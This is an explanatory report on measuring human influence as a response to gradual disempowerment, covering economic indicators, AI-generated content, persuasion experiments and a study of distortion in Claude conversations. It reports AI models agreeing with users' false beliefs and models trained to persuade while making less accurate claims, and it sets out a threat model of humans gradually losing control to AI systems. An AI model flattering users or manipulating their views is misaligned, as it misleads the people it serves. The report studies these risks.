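# Measuring human influence as a response to gradual disempowerment

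## What the 2025 paper proposed to measure, and why

Gradual disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over society as AI systems replace people in many small steps, with no sudden takeover. Most writing on catastrophic AI risk deals with faster events, such as a person misusing a powerful system or a system escaping its makers and seizing control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued that humanity could end up in much the same position without either event, even if each AI system did what its owner asked. Jan Kulveit works in a research group at Charles University and Raymond Douglas at Telic Research; their coauthors are Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. The paper came out in January 2025, and a conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, followed in July.

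The first response the 2025 paper proposed was to measure the loss of human influence. It called for indicators of how much people and AI systems each shape the economy, culture and the state. Indicators are numbers that people can collect as signs of something they can't observe directly. The proposal takes up only a few hundred words of a long paper, and it makes little sense without the argument before it.

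### Why influence could drain away

Kulveit and colleagues call the economy, culture and the state "societal systems", meaning large structures that people both shape and depend on. They think these systems serve people reasonably well today, though they don't claim that the systems are just or that everyone gets what they want from them. They use "alignment", a term AI researchers usually apply to a single AI system, to mean how well a societal system satisfies what people want.

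Explicit and implicit alignment keep a societal system serving people. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts like voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing one product over another. Implicit alignment comes from the system's need for human work and thought, and it operates whether or not anyone intends it. Shops sell coffee to people who have money, and those people mostly have money because somebody needs their work. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its taxpayers productive. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. "Gradual Disempowerment" suggests that people may underrate implicit alignment because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

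AI could remove the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into others. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but someone still has to know what to calculate. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work better and more cheaply, there may be no other tasks for people to move into, and firms or governments that keep people involved anyway will fall behind rivals that don't. People's explicit means of influence weaken along with the implicit ones. A strike has little force when AI can do the strikers' jobs, and people without wages have less money to influence the market. In culture, AI systems can write, compose and keep people company, so ideas increasingly reach people from machines or pass between machines with no person involved.

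The argument depends most on the step from "no longer needed" to "no longer served", and the evidence for that step is mostly historical analogy. The main example in *Gradual Disempowerment* is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on oil or similar income and so depends less on its citizens, who tend to have less say. People often cite Norway, where oil pays for about a quarter of government spending, as proof that a mature democracy can survive such wealth. Douglas discussed Norway later in 2025 in *gradual disempowerment monthly roundup*, an informal news digest, but drew no firm lesson from it. Dependence on citizens probably matters a good deal, but it can't be the only thing that sustains a democracy.

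Losing influence in one system also makes it easier to lose in others. Companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, and friendlier laws and attitudes then bring them more profits. Attempts to repair one system can also reduce people's influence in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, household budgets recover, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from one system to another. Indicators that track only one system could therefore mislead, because household income could recover while political influence fell.

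### Why prosperity could hide it

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than now, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In politics, relative disempowerment means that people still vote, but their politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Absolute disempowerment means that the state threatens basic freedoms and citizens can't follow the rules without an AI's help.

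Relative disempowerment is the harder kind to notice, because the usual measures of success would all improve. If an economy grows tenfold while workers' share of income falls from 60 percent to 12 percent, their total income still doubles, from 0.6 to 1.2 times the size of the original economy. Wages and living standards would reach record highs. Politics would also appear to improve in the paper's scenario, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services.

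One of the most common replies to the paper was that none of this matters much if the economy grows faster than the human share of it shrinks. Douglas himself listed this among the replies he wanted someone to work out properly. It is a serious answer to worries about poverty but a weaker one to worries about control, because people with a comfortable income and no leverage keep that income only as long as someone else chooses to keep paying it.

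### The proposed indicators

The list in section 6.2 of *Gradual Disempowerment* is short, and its items are of quite different kinds.

| System | What to track | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labor share: the part of national income that pays for human work | Share |
| Economy | AI share of GDP, counted apart from labor and from other capital | Share |
| Economy | Fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make | Share |
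| Economy | Spending by AI systems without human supervision | Amount |
| Economy | Distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centered industries | Indirect sign |
| Culture | Proportion of widely consumed content that people, as against AI, mainly create | Share |
| Culture | How common and how deep relationships between people and AI are | Amount |
| Culture | Changes in the way culture passes from one person to another | Indirect sign |
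| Culture | AI's ability to move people emotionally, write persuasive prose or invent ideologies | Test of ability |
| Culture | The influence of AI systems on their users, monitored while the systems run | Direct observation |
| State | Complexity of legislation | Indirect sign |
| State | Role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security forces | Extent of use |
| State | How well traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes | Direct test of influence |

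The separate AI share of GDP is the most original of the economic items. National accounts divide income between labor and capital, so the earnings of AI systems would normally count as capital income, along with rents and the returns on factories. A falling labor share alone doesn't show whether the difference went to AI systems or to landlords. The items on corporate decisions and unsupervised spending are meant to track who makes decisions, which can change even when the distribution of income doesn't. For example, a company could pay its human staff well and still let software choose its suppliers, investments and next hires.

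Only four of the thirteen items are shares, and the labor share compares income from human work with income from all other sources, not just AI. The complexity of legislation is a loose proxy for whether people can still understand the law they live under, because legislatures can write tangled statutes without any help from AI. The persuasion tests measure what a model could do to people's opinions, so a model could score high on them and still have no effect because nobody talks to it. But these tests can give a result before the effect has spread through a population, which a count of published articles can't do.

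The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms is the only item on the list that directly measures whether people's wishes change an outcome. It is also the vaguest, as Kulveit and colleagues name no election, law or survey from which to calculate it. They add that narrower systems, such as research and education, should have their own metrics.

Because trouble in one system spreads to the others, the paper also proposes tracking how the systems affect one another. It suggests early-warning signs for feedback loops, studies of similar dynamics in past technological transitions, and an analysis of how far AI takes part in turning one kind of power into another, for example through lobbying and financial regulation. Douglas wrote in his roundup that he used to describe AI lobbyists as the typical way for economic power to become political power, but a campaign run by people came first. The venture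 capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were putting $100 million into political influence. A measure of AI participation in lobbying might have stayed near zero throughout. Douglas concluded that disempowerment should generally start with humans acting "for their own local reasons". An indicator that tracks only AI in human roles will miss that early stage.

### What the proposal leaves open

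After the list, the paper poses three research questions. The first is how to tell augmentation, where AI helps people do what they want to do, from displacement, where it takes over their say in the result. The answer determines how to read nearly every row of the table, since a rise in AI use could mean either. The second is at what thresholds or tipping points human influence becomes critically weak. Knowing these would show when a trend has become alarming. The third is how to judge whether an intervention works, which matters to any government that pays for a remedy and wants to know if it helped.

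The proposal also lacks an exact definition of influence, data sources, weights for combining the indicators, and threshold values. The lack of a definition has been the most persistent of these gaps. Well over a year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeated the three questions almost unchanged and called for a formal framework that clearly defines disempowerment, even for the much smaller field of military AI.

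Kulveit and colleagues admit to a deeper problem, which is that for many of the systems they want to measure, "we lack external reference points to measure their degree of alignment." No known society serves its people perfectly, or not at all, so researchers can't calibrate a measure of the present one as they would calibrate a thermometer with ice and boiling water. They can still track change from some starting date, but that only helps if they roughly understand the starting level. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026), a forum post, notes that the argument assumes societal systems are now aligned well enough for people to correct their mistakes. If that estimate is wrong, everything built on it needs to be re-examined.

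Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that human control over states is "already very weak in a lot of ways", and that Western governments have treated people well mainly because they needed them. That fits the paper, which gives the most weight to implicit alignment. But if votes and protests never had much force by themselves, the political indicators might barely change while the state's need for its people, the main reason it treated them well, was disappearing.

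Measurement is the first of four kinds of response in the paper. Another is to limit AI influence through required human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and social norms. The authors expect these limits to work mostly as stopgaps, because anyone who gives up profit to respect them has a reason to get around them. They also want to strengthen human influence, with faster and more representative democratic processes or AI delegates that argue faithfully for a person's interests. The last response, which they call system-wide alignment, is to work out how a whole civilization of people and AI systems could go on serving human values. They concede that the other three, including measurement, depend on a clearer idea of what that would look like than they have now.

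### From a list to an index

Douglas returned to the subject on May 29, 2025, in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a list of work he hoped other people would take up. His questions about indicators are more practical than the paper's. He asked which features of the world matter, how to measure or at least approximate them, how to forecast their values, and how a portfolio of indicators should allow for things that are important but hard to measure. He also asked how to make the results useful to governments, which might have their own reasons to want less human influence, and how to act on an indicator without spoiling it, since people who target a number soon find ways to improve it without improving what it measures. He called this the project he most wished he could do himself, but said he was making no effort to do it.

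Some of the 2025 paper's authors have also measured a related problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain, Douglas and colleagues (2026), including Duvenaud, studied disempowerment within individual people's use of AI. They treat gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive, and they suggest a link between the two. If teams of people and AI produce work that departs from what people alone would value, and still outcompete people working alone, then a growing share of the important work in the economy and culture will also depart from human values.

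The most direct successor to the 2025 list is the Gradual Disempowerment Index, which Duvenaud described near the end of the same interview. The interview was recorded on August 21, 2025, according to Wiblin's episode notes, and published in January 2026. He said he was doing little of the work himself and credited "Deger, Jan, some other people", meaning Turan, Kulveit and collaborators he didn't name. The index would ask experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, concrete questions about whether a loss of control is going to happen. It would record expectations about the future, whereas most of the 2025 indicators describe the present.

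Writing the questions had proved hard because someone has to define what it means for a group of people to want something and be unable to get it. Duvenaud had suggested watching for a steep fall in sexually transmitted diseases, as a sign that people had withdrawn into isolated virtual lives, but then pointed out that a public health success could cause the same fall. He compared the situation to that of a turkey, which gets more evidence of the farmer's good will with every feeding until the day it is slaughtered.

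Turan is well placed to build such an index as chief executive of Metaculus, a forecasting platform that already publishes similar ones. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how one works: forecasters put probabilities on many specific events, such as a party keeping an opponent off the ballot in a state election, and the index rises when those probabilities do. But in July 2026 Metaculus listed only three indexes, none about gradual disempowerment. The nearest, the AI Diffusion Index, has 21 questions on how quickly society will adopt AI by 2030, which reveal little about who makes decisions. There was still no sign of a public version of Turan and Kulveit's index in late 2026. An unsigned website, *Tracking AI Influence*, aims to collect indicators of AI's role in society, but has no stated connection to their project.

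Metaculus has done the most work on employment. Frazier and Turan (2026) discussed its Labor Automation Forecasting Hub in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode from May. The hub's forecasters think total US employment could fall by 2035, and their forecasts differ sharply from the official projections of the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

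## Measuring the human share of the economy

The economy is the easiest of the three societal systems to measure, because governments already count most of the money that moves through it. The economic indicators on the 2025 list get harder to compute the more directly they measure who makes decisions.

### Labor share

The labor share can be measured with existing data. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) calculates it by dividing what businesses pay for work, including benefits, by the value of what they produce. In September it reported a labor share of 52.8 percent for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The figure covers nonfarm businesses and excludes government.

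Self-employed people complicate the calculation. A carpenter who works alone has a single income that combines pay for labor with a return on the van and tools, and nobody records the split. The Bureau assumes that self-employed people are paid the same for an hour of labor as employees in the sector. If the carpenter makes $80,000 from 2,000 hours of work and employees earn $30 an hour, then $60,000 counts as labor income and the remaining $20,000 as capital income. The International Labour Organization also adds an estimate for the self-employed to its figures for 2004 to 2025, which appear in Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)*. These estimates could matter more as AI spreads. A designer who runs a dozen AI agents might earn five times as much for the same hours, and the Bureau's method would count nearly all of the increase as capital income.

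Another US figure covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay and benefits. These fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That put 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income. Corporate profits reached a record share in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

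*Gradual Disempowerment* says the labor share has stayed at about 60 percent of US GDP for over a century. That figure comes from a different dataset, so subtracting 52.8 or 49.6 from 60 doesn't give the size of the fall. In the Bureau's own series, the labor share was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, so it has fallen about 11 points in 26 years. In that series, it was already drifting down long before the 2025 paper described it as stable.

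Most of that drop also came before current AI. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, put the average labor share at 62.4 percent in the 1980s and 55.5 percent since 2020. GDN Online listed weaker unions and the move of well-paid factory jobs to cheaper countries as the usual explanations for the long decline. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the latest record low largely predate the AI boom. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, attributed those gains to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. Daco doesn't expect the decline to stop at 50 percent if the gains stay concentrated in a few firms. But Roytburg also noted that in the 1990s a few technology companies took the early gains and wage growth followed, so a low labor share early in a boom may not last.

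Scheid disagreed about the cause, attributing the decline at least partly to AI. The decline has sped up, which leaves some room for that view. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* series, the third-quarter figure was 1.6 percent lower than a year earlier. That is a fall of a little under one percentage point, about twice the yearly average since 2000. But unusually high profits for any other reason would have the same effect. Revisions also make the recent trend less certain. The latest figure Scheid had at the end of June was 54.1 percent, and by September the Bureau's first-quarter figure was 53.7 percent, a difference about as large as an average year's decline.

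A falling labor share doesn't show that AI caused the fall. A steady share wouldn't be very reassuring, because a chief executive's salary counts as labor income just as a cleaner's does. If companies replaced thousands of clerks and spent the savings on salaries for a few star engineers, the labor share wouldn't change.

### AI share of GDP

A separate AI share would help settle the disagreement between Daco and Scheid, but national accounts record income from an AI system as its owner's profit. To separate that income, statisticians would have to impute it, which means estimating a payment that nobody recorded.

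AI's contribution is easiest to measure at a company that sells access to AI models, because statisticians can take its recorded revenue and subtract the cost of electricity, staff and rented computers. It is much harder to measure when other companies use AI in their own work. Suppose an insurer pays $1 million a year for an AI system to handle claims, and people used to do that work for $10 million. Statisticians could value the system's contribution at $1 million, its market price, or at $10 million, the cost of the people it replaced. They could also add the insurer's extra profit to the price, but they would first need a way to work out how much of that profit came from the AI rather than from the insurer's brand or customers.

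These choices give increasingly different results over time. If rival insurers buy the same system, competition will push premiums down and most of the savings will go to customers. The insurers' profits will return to roughly their old level, and the AI's market price may keep falling. AI then handles every claim but accounts for a tiny share of GDP. An AI share based on market prices could therefore stay low even if AI did most of the work. Replacement cost avoids this problem but can overstate AI's share, because people use cheap AI for jobs they would never have paid a person to do, like summarizing every email they receive.

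Spending on AI equipment does not measure the human share of the economy. Roytburg cited figures compiled by the economist Joseph Politano, in which US net imports of large computers, the customs category for AI servers, rose from about $50 billion a year through 2023 to an annual rate of $450 billion in 2026. GDP counts an imported server as investment and subtracts the same amount as an import, so the server's direct effect on GDP is zero. Any income it produces comes later and is recorded as somebody's profit, which brings back the original problem.

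### A larger economy and a smaller share

The following invented numbers illustrate how the two shares would behave if statisticians had solved all these problems, with prices and population held constant.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 80 |
| Income traced to AI | 0 | 70 |
| Other capital income | 40 | 50 |
| Labor share | 60% | 40% |
| AI share | 0% | 35% |

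The labor share has fallen by 20 percentage points and more than a third of all income goes to AI, yet wages have risen by a third. People have been disempowered in relative terms, but show no sign of hardship.

Critics of the 2025 paper also had this case in mind when they argued that people lose nothing by receiving a smaller share of a larger economy. Wages would have fallen only if the labor share had dropped below 30 percent. The objection seems right about living standards over the next few years, but only if the supply of what people need grows along with the economy, a condition the table does not show.

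The supply of land is fixed. If its price doubles along with total income, workers in the example, whose wages could once have paid for 60 plots, can now pay for 40. They can buy a third more of most things but a third less land. Duvenaud told Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that people might live very comfortably for a long period while the machine economy grew around them. The frightening phase would come later, after the economy had doubled enough times to make some basic resource scarce again, perhaps land or power, and people had to compete with machines for it. If Duvenaud is right, the labor share could fall for a long time before living standards did.

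The ownership objection is that as long as people own the AI systems, the 70 units of AI income also go to people. People then receive all 200 units, and a 35 percent AI share doesn't mean that AI holds 35 percent of the income. Wiblin raised this with Duvenaud, asking why people wouldn't be strongly protected if the profits from AI went to human owners and made them richer than ever.

Duvenaud replied with the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, but they had little part in the new wealth. As far as he understands, they ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. He made the same point about kings, who once owned everything and held absolute power but ended up as figureheads with a small share of the surplus.

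The aristocrats are the weaker of Duvenaud's two examples. They owned land when the new fortunes came from industry, whereas someone with shares in AI companies owns the asset that is growing. Their history does support the narrower claim that owning capital isn't enough to keep power during rapid technological growth. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites it for that claim, by way of an essay by Millidge. The king is closer to what Duvenaud fears, which is a small group who formally own an economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's but produce and decide nothing. He doubts that others would go on respecting their property rights indefinitely. Douglas expects the same in his follow-up to *Gradual Disempowerment*, and complains that many models assume property rights will hold.

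Duvenaud called this one of the fuzzier parts of the story and conceded that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep some small rent forever. The ownership objection is fairly strong for as long as courts and governments enforce the owners' claims, but it applies much less to people who own no AI. The 70 units could go to pension funds that cover the whole population or to a few hundred founders, and the AI share would be 35 percent either way. The 2025 list also suggests comparing the wealth of AI-heavy and human-centered industries, but that wouldn't show who owns the wealth. Reports of the AI share therefore need to include figures on who owns the AI companies.

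### Who makes corporate decisions

People can keep their income but lose their influence over decisions, so the 2025 list also includes the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. To measure this fraction, researchers first need to define what counts as a major corporate decision and when an AI system has mainly made it.

A large retailer may set millions of prices a year and buy a competitor once a decade. If statisticians count every decision equally, the purchase will barely affect the result, but if they weight decisions by the money involved, it can outweigh a year of pricing. To define a "major" decision, they could use limits that companies already set for themselves, such as the sum above which a board must approve a contract. It is harder to define when a human "mainly" made a decision. If an AI system ranks 400 suppliers and a manager picks the one at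 the top, the manager formally made the decision. A company could record how often its managers depart from the AI's recommendation, but a low rate could mean either that the advice is good or that managers approve it without real review.

Existing company studies mostly cover jobs and tasks. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) summarized an April report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on more than 20 companies, where workers were spending more time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic interviewed people at 58 companies that use its Claude models. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles around AI. Both studies describe changes in who does the work, but readers can only guess from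 these how control over decisions has changed.

Anthropic's study of its own staff comes closer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August 2026, interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even employees in nontechnical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and many had therefore turned to building tools to monitor the agents. An AI developer is hardly a typical company, but other firms could also measure reading time, which limits how many decisions people can really be making.

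The Anthropic Economic Index, the largest regular source of usage data, sorts conversations with Claude into automation and augmentation. In automation, the user gives an instruction and Claude carries it out, with little further input from the user beyond corrections. In augmentation, the user works through a task with Claude, learns from it or asks it to check something. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classed 77 percent of business use through its programming interface as automation, compared with about 50 percent of use on the Claude.ai website.

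The later figures don't show a steady rise in automation. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reported slightly more augmentation on the website and much less automation through the programming interface. It seems unlikely that businesses took back control that quickly. The mix of traffic had changed, with more coding moving to the programming interface, where Claude Code, a coding tool, breaks a job into many small requests that the index labels as separate tasks. The text of the June edition, still the latest on Anthropic's dashboard in mid-November, gives no overall split between automation and augmentation.

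The categories also don't reliably show who decides. "Translate this document" counts as automation, although the original text determines nearly everything about the result. If an executive discusses a merger with Claude at length and then does whatever it suggests, the conversation would probably count as augmentation. In January, Anthropic (2026) introduced a measure that is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues wanted. It rates how much Claude decides for itself, and the June edition uses a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme).

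On that scale, Anthropic (2026) found that sessions in Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than ordinary conversations. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. A gap remained when both ran on the same class of model. People may therefore hand over more decisions just because they switch products, even when the AI's capabilities stay the same.

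Some evidence pointed the other way. Conversations about work from higher-paid occupations had about one and a half times as many turns as those from the lowest-paid group, so people stayed involved where the work was most valuable. Among about 9,700 users surveyed, those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. The respondents weren't a representative sample, and their optimism is weak evidence about influence, since people who are losing influence gradually may not notice.

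All these figures describe users of Anthropic's products, and Anthropic has an interest in how they look. A proper survey would have to sample firms and ask about particular decisions. It could also measure how easily people could take back control, as a member of Anthropic's societal impacts team proposed in the talk *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*. For example, a company whose buyers could choose suppliers without AI next week could take back control more easily than one that has lost the staff who knew how.

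### Spending without supervision

Payments leave better records than decisions do. Now that consumer AI agents can make purchases, banks and card networks could in principle add up what those agents spend if each payment were marked as started by an agent. An ordinary payment record shows the payer, seller, amount and time, but not whether a person chose the item.

Suppose three households each have an agent that spends $40 on detergent. In the first, someone chose the brand and the shop. In the second, someone told the agent to keep the cupboard stocked. In the third, someone gave the agent a monthly budget and never looked at what it bought. The payment records would be identical, even if they marked purchases made by agents. To measure unsupervised spending, the records would also have to include what the person had approved, whether a single purchase, a standing instruction or only a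 spending limit. Payment companies may have a reason to keep such records anyway, to settle disputes over purchases that customers say they never wanted.

Business spending is also hard to interpret because software has traded shares for years. A program that buys and sells the same $1,000 of stock 500 times in a day makes $500,000 of purchases but controls no more money than when it started. Financial trades would need a separate count, or they would outweigh all other spending. In the March edition of its index, Anthropic found that automated trading and market monitoring had at least doubled their share of API requests in three months. However, that category includes proposing investments and informing traders, so a person may still have placed the order, and a share of requests can't be converted into dollars.

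Purchases that people never see also make consumer spending a weaker sign of human influence. In their 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and take this as evidence that human wants drive most demand. But an agent's purchases for a household count as consumer spending too, so the figure could stay at 70 percent while agents chose more and more of what households buy.

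## Measuring human influence on culture and politics

Culture has no equivalent of the national accounts, so there is no official figure for how much of it AI makes. Researchers instead sample articles, web pages or songs and run them through detectors, which are programs that use patterns in a work to estimate whether AI made it.

### What AI makes and what people see

The highest recent estimate is for new online articles. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, averaged the results of three commercial detectors on 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. By this measure, AI had mainly written 49.9 percent of the articles published in the first quarter of 2026. The share reached 36 percent within a year of ChatGPT's launch but has stayed close to half since early 2025.

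Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used the same archive but counted old pages as well as new ones. They estimated that in August 2026 about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. That share was growing by about 8 percentage points a year, up from under 5 points a year in 2023 and 2024.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) also used Common Crawl and one of the same detectors, but got a much lower figure. It found signs of AI in about 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026, and in 35 percent of pages dated after ChatGPT's launch, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33 percent of English-only pages. They corrected for detector errors and Pew didn't, but it isn't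 clear that this accounts for a threefold gap. Until someone explains the gap, neither figure makes a good baseline.

Estimates for news and music are narrower. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,000 articles from about 1,500 newspapers through the detector Pangram, which flagged 9.1 percent as partly or wholly AI-generated. The streaming service Deezer, which has its own detector, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

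All of these figures measure what AI produces, but people seem to read and hear much less of it. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) cited another Graphite study in which AI had written only 14 percent of the articles that ranked in Google search. The gap is similar in the other media.

| Medium | AI share of what exists or arrives | AI share closer to the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Online articles | 49.9% of new articles | 14% of articles ranking in Google search |
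| Web pages | 24% of all pages | 11.6% of pages on the best-connected sites |
| US newspapers | 9.3% of articles at smaller papers | 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 |
| Music on Deezer | Over 50% of new tracks on peak days | 1 to 3% of streams |

Counting the songs produced gives a song that nobody plays the same weight as a hit. Even the streaming figure overstates human listening, because up to 85 percent of the streams of AI tracks on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent, mostly attempts to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, human listening to AI tracks could be under half a percent of all streams.

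But Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so its low figure is partly the result of company policy, and listeners elsewhere may hear more AI music. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reported that 57 percent of some 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a separate survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. The two groups were different, and one track isn't much, but listeners' own reports are probably a poor source for this indicator.

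The 2025 list includes a question about "widely-consumed" content, which calls for weighting content by the attention it gets. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a formula that multiplies AI's share of the time people spend on each medium by a weight for that medium's importance, adds up the results and subtracts the total from 1. If AI accounted for 20 percent of reading time and 2 percent of listening time, and the two counted equally, the human score would be 0.89. Sahoo would let citizens' assemblies choose the weights. Nobody has tried the index, and platforms own most of the data on attention.

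The score has to be a share, because human culture could grow in volume while losing influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now produce more elaborate work and reach more people than before, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

### Correcting for detector errors

Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text. If both error rates are known, a simple formula corrects for them:

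true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the fraction of human texts the detector wrongly flags, and the detection rate is the fraction of AI texts it catches. Suppose a hypothetical detector with a false-positive rate of 3 percent and a detection rate of 80 percent flags 5 percent of articles. The true share of AI articles is then (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 2.6 percent. Of 1,000 articles, AI wrote 26, and the detector catches 21 of them. It also flags 29 of the 974 that people wrote, so more than half of the flagged articles are human work.

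When AI text is rare, the corrected estimate depends heavily on the detector's false-positive rate. If that rate were 1 percent instead of 3, the true share in the example would be about 5 percent, nearly double the original result. The correction makes little difference when AI text is common and the detector is good. Graphite tested its detectors on articles from before ChatGPT and on articles it had AI models write, and found average false-positive and false-negative rates below 2 percent. Putting those rates into the formula moves its estimate only from 49.9 to about 49.6 percent.

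AI-text detectors' error rates vary with the material. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15 percent of AI text in languages other than English. They therefore used a statistical model that estimates error rates separately for different kinds of page and carries the uncertainty into the final figure. Graphite's tests didn't cover articles that AI drafted and a person then rewrote, which may be common.

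Even a perfect detector wouldn't show whose ideas a text contains. Russell and colleagues also checked opinion pieces in three national newspapers and found that Pangram flagged them about six times as often as news articles in the same papers. Some of the flagged pieces were by US senators and governors, according to their bylines. A senator might have dictated every argument and had AI tidy the prose, or might have asked AI for 800 words on tariffs and published the result under their own name. In the first case, the senator has lost almost no influence over the piece, but the detector could give both pieces the same label.

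### Companions and persuasion

Surveys of relationships with AI give different figures depending on what they count. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), from the US nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that 72 percent of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and about half used one regularly. Its definition included general chatbots that teenagers used as companions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that a third of British adults had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year, but only 4 percent did so daily.

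The daily figure is a better indicator of depth, but it still doesn't show whether AI is replacing other people. Sahoo's index would divide the time people spend with each other by the total time they spend with people and AI. Someone who spends three hours a day with friends and one with a chatbot would score 0.75. The score would be the same whether the hour with the chatbot replaced time with friends or time watching television, so researchers would need to follow the same people over time to tell the difference.

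Researchers can test persuasion by experiment. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues recruited nearly 77,000 British adults and tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues. They compared the views of people who had talked to a persuasive model with those of a control group. Extra training in persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue added up to 27 percent. Model size and tailoring arguments to the person made less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

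Persuasion tests used as an indicator could therefore miss much of what a campaign could do with a model after some extra training, if they test only the version its developer released. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas most voters can end the conversation.

### Distortion in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, the January 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues, comes closest to the 2025 proposal to monitor AI's influence on its users. The study treats people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgments that aren't their own, or act against their own values.

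They illustrate this with a plan to clear a forest. Someone might come away from a chatbot believing that the forest is only degraded scrubland, which is reality distortion. Someone else might know the facts but absorb the chatbot's view that economic needs matter more than wildlife, which is value judgment distortion. A third person might want to save the forest but send the authorities an AI-written comment that doesn't express that view, which is action distortion.

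Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of all three in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95 percent of the time. That is a loose test, since a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

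Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software.

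Claude rarely invented falsehoods in these conversations and more often agreed with what users already believed, for instance that relatives or the government were spying on them. In the clearest cases of action distortion, users asked for the exact words to send to a partner and appeared to send them unchanged.

The ratings measure only potential distortion of a person's beliefs or actions, because researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what the person truly values or did next. Users showed signs of having adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations. In 0.018 percent, they showed signs of having acted against their values, such as regret over a message they had sent. These figures are probably underestimates, since the study looked at each conversation separately and a user who regrets something a week later may never tell the chatbot.

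Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. This was partly because people talked more about high-risk subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects.

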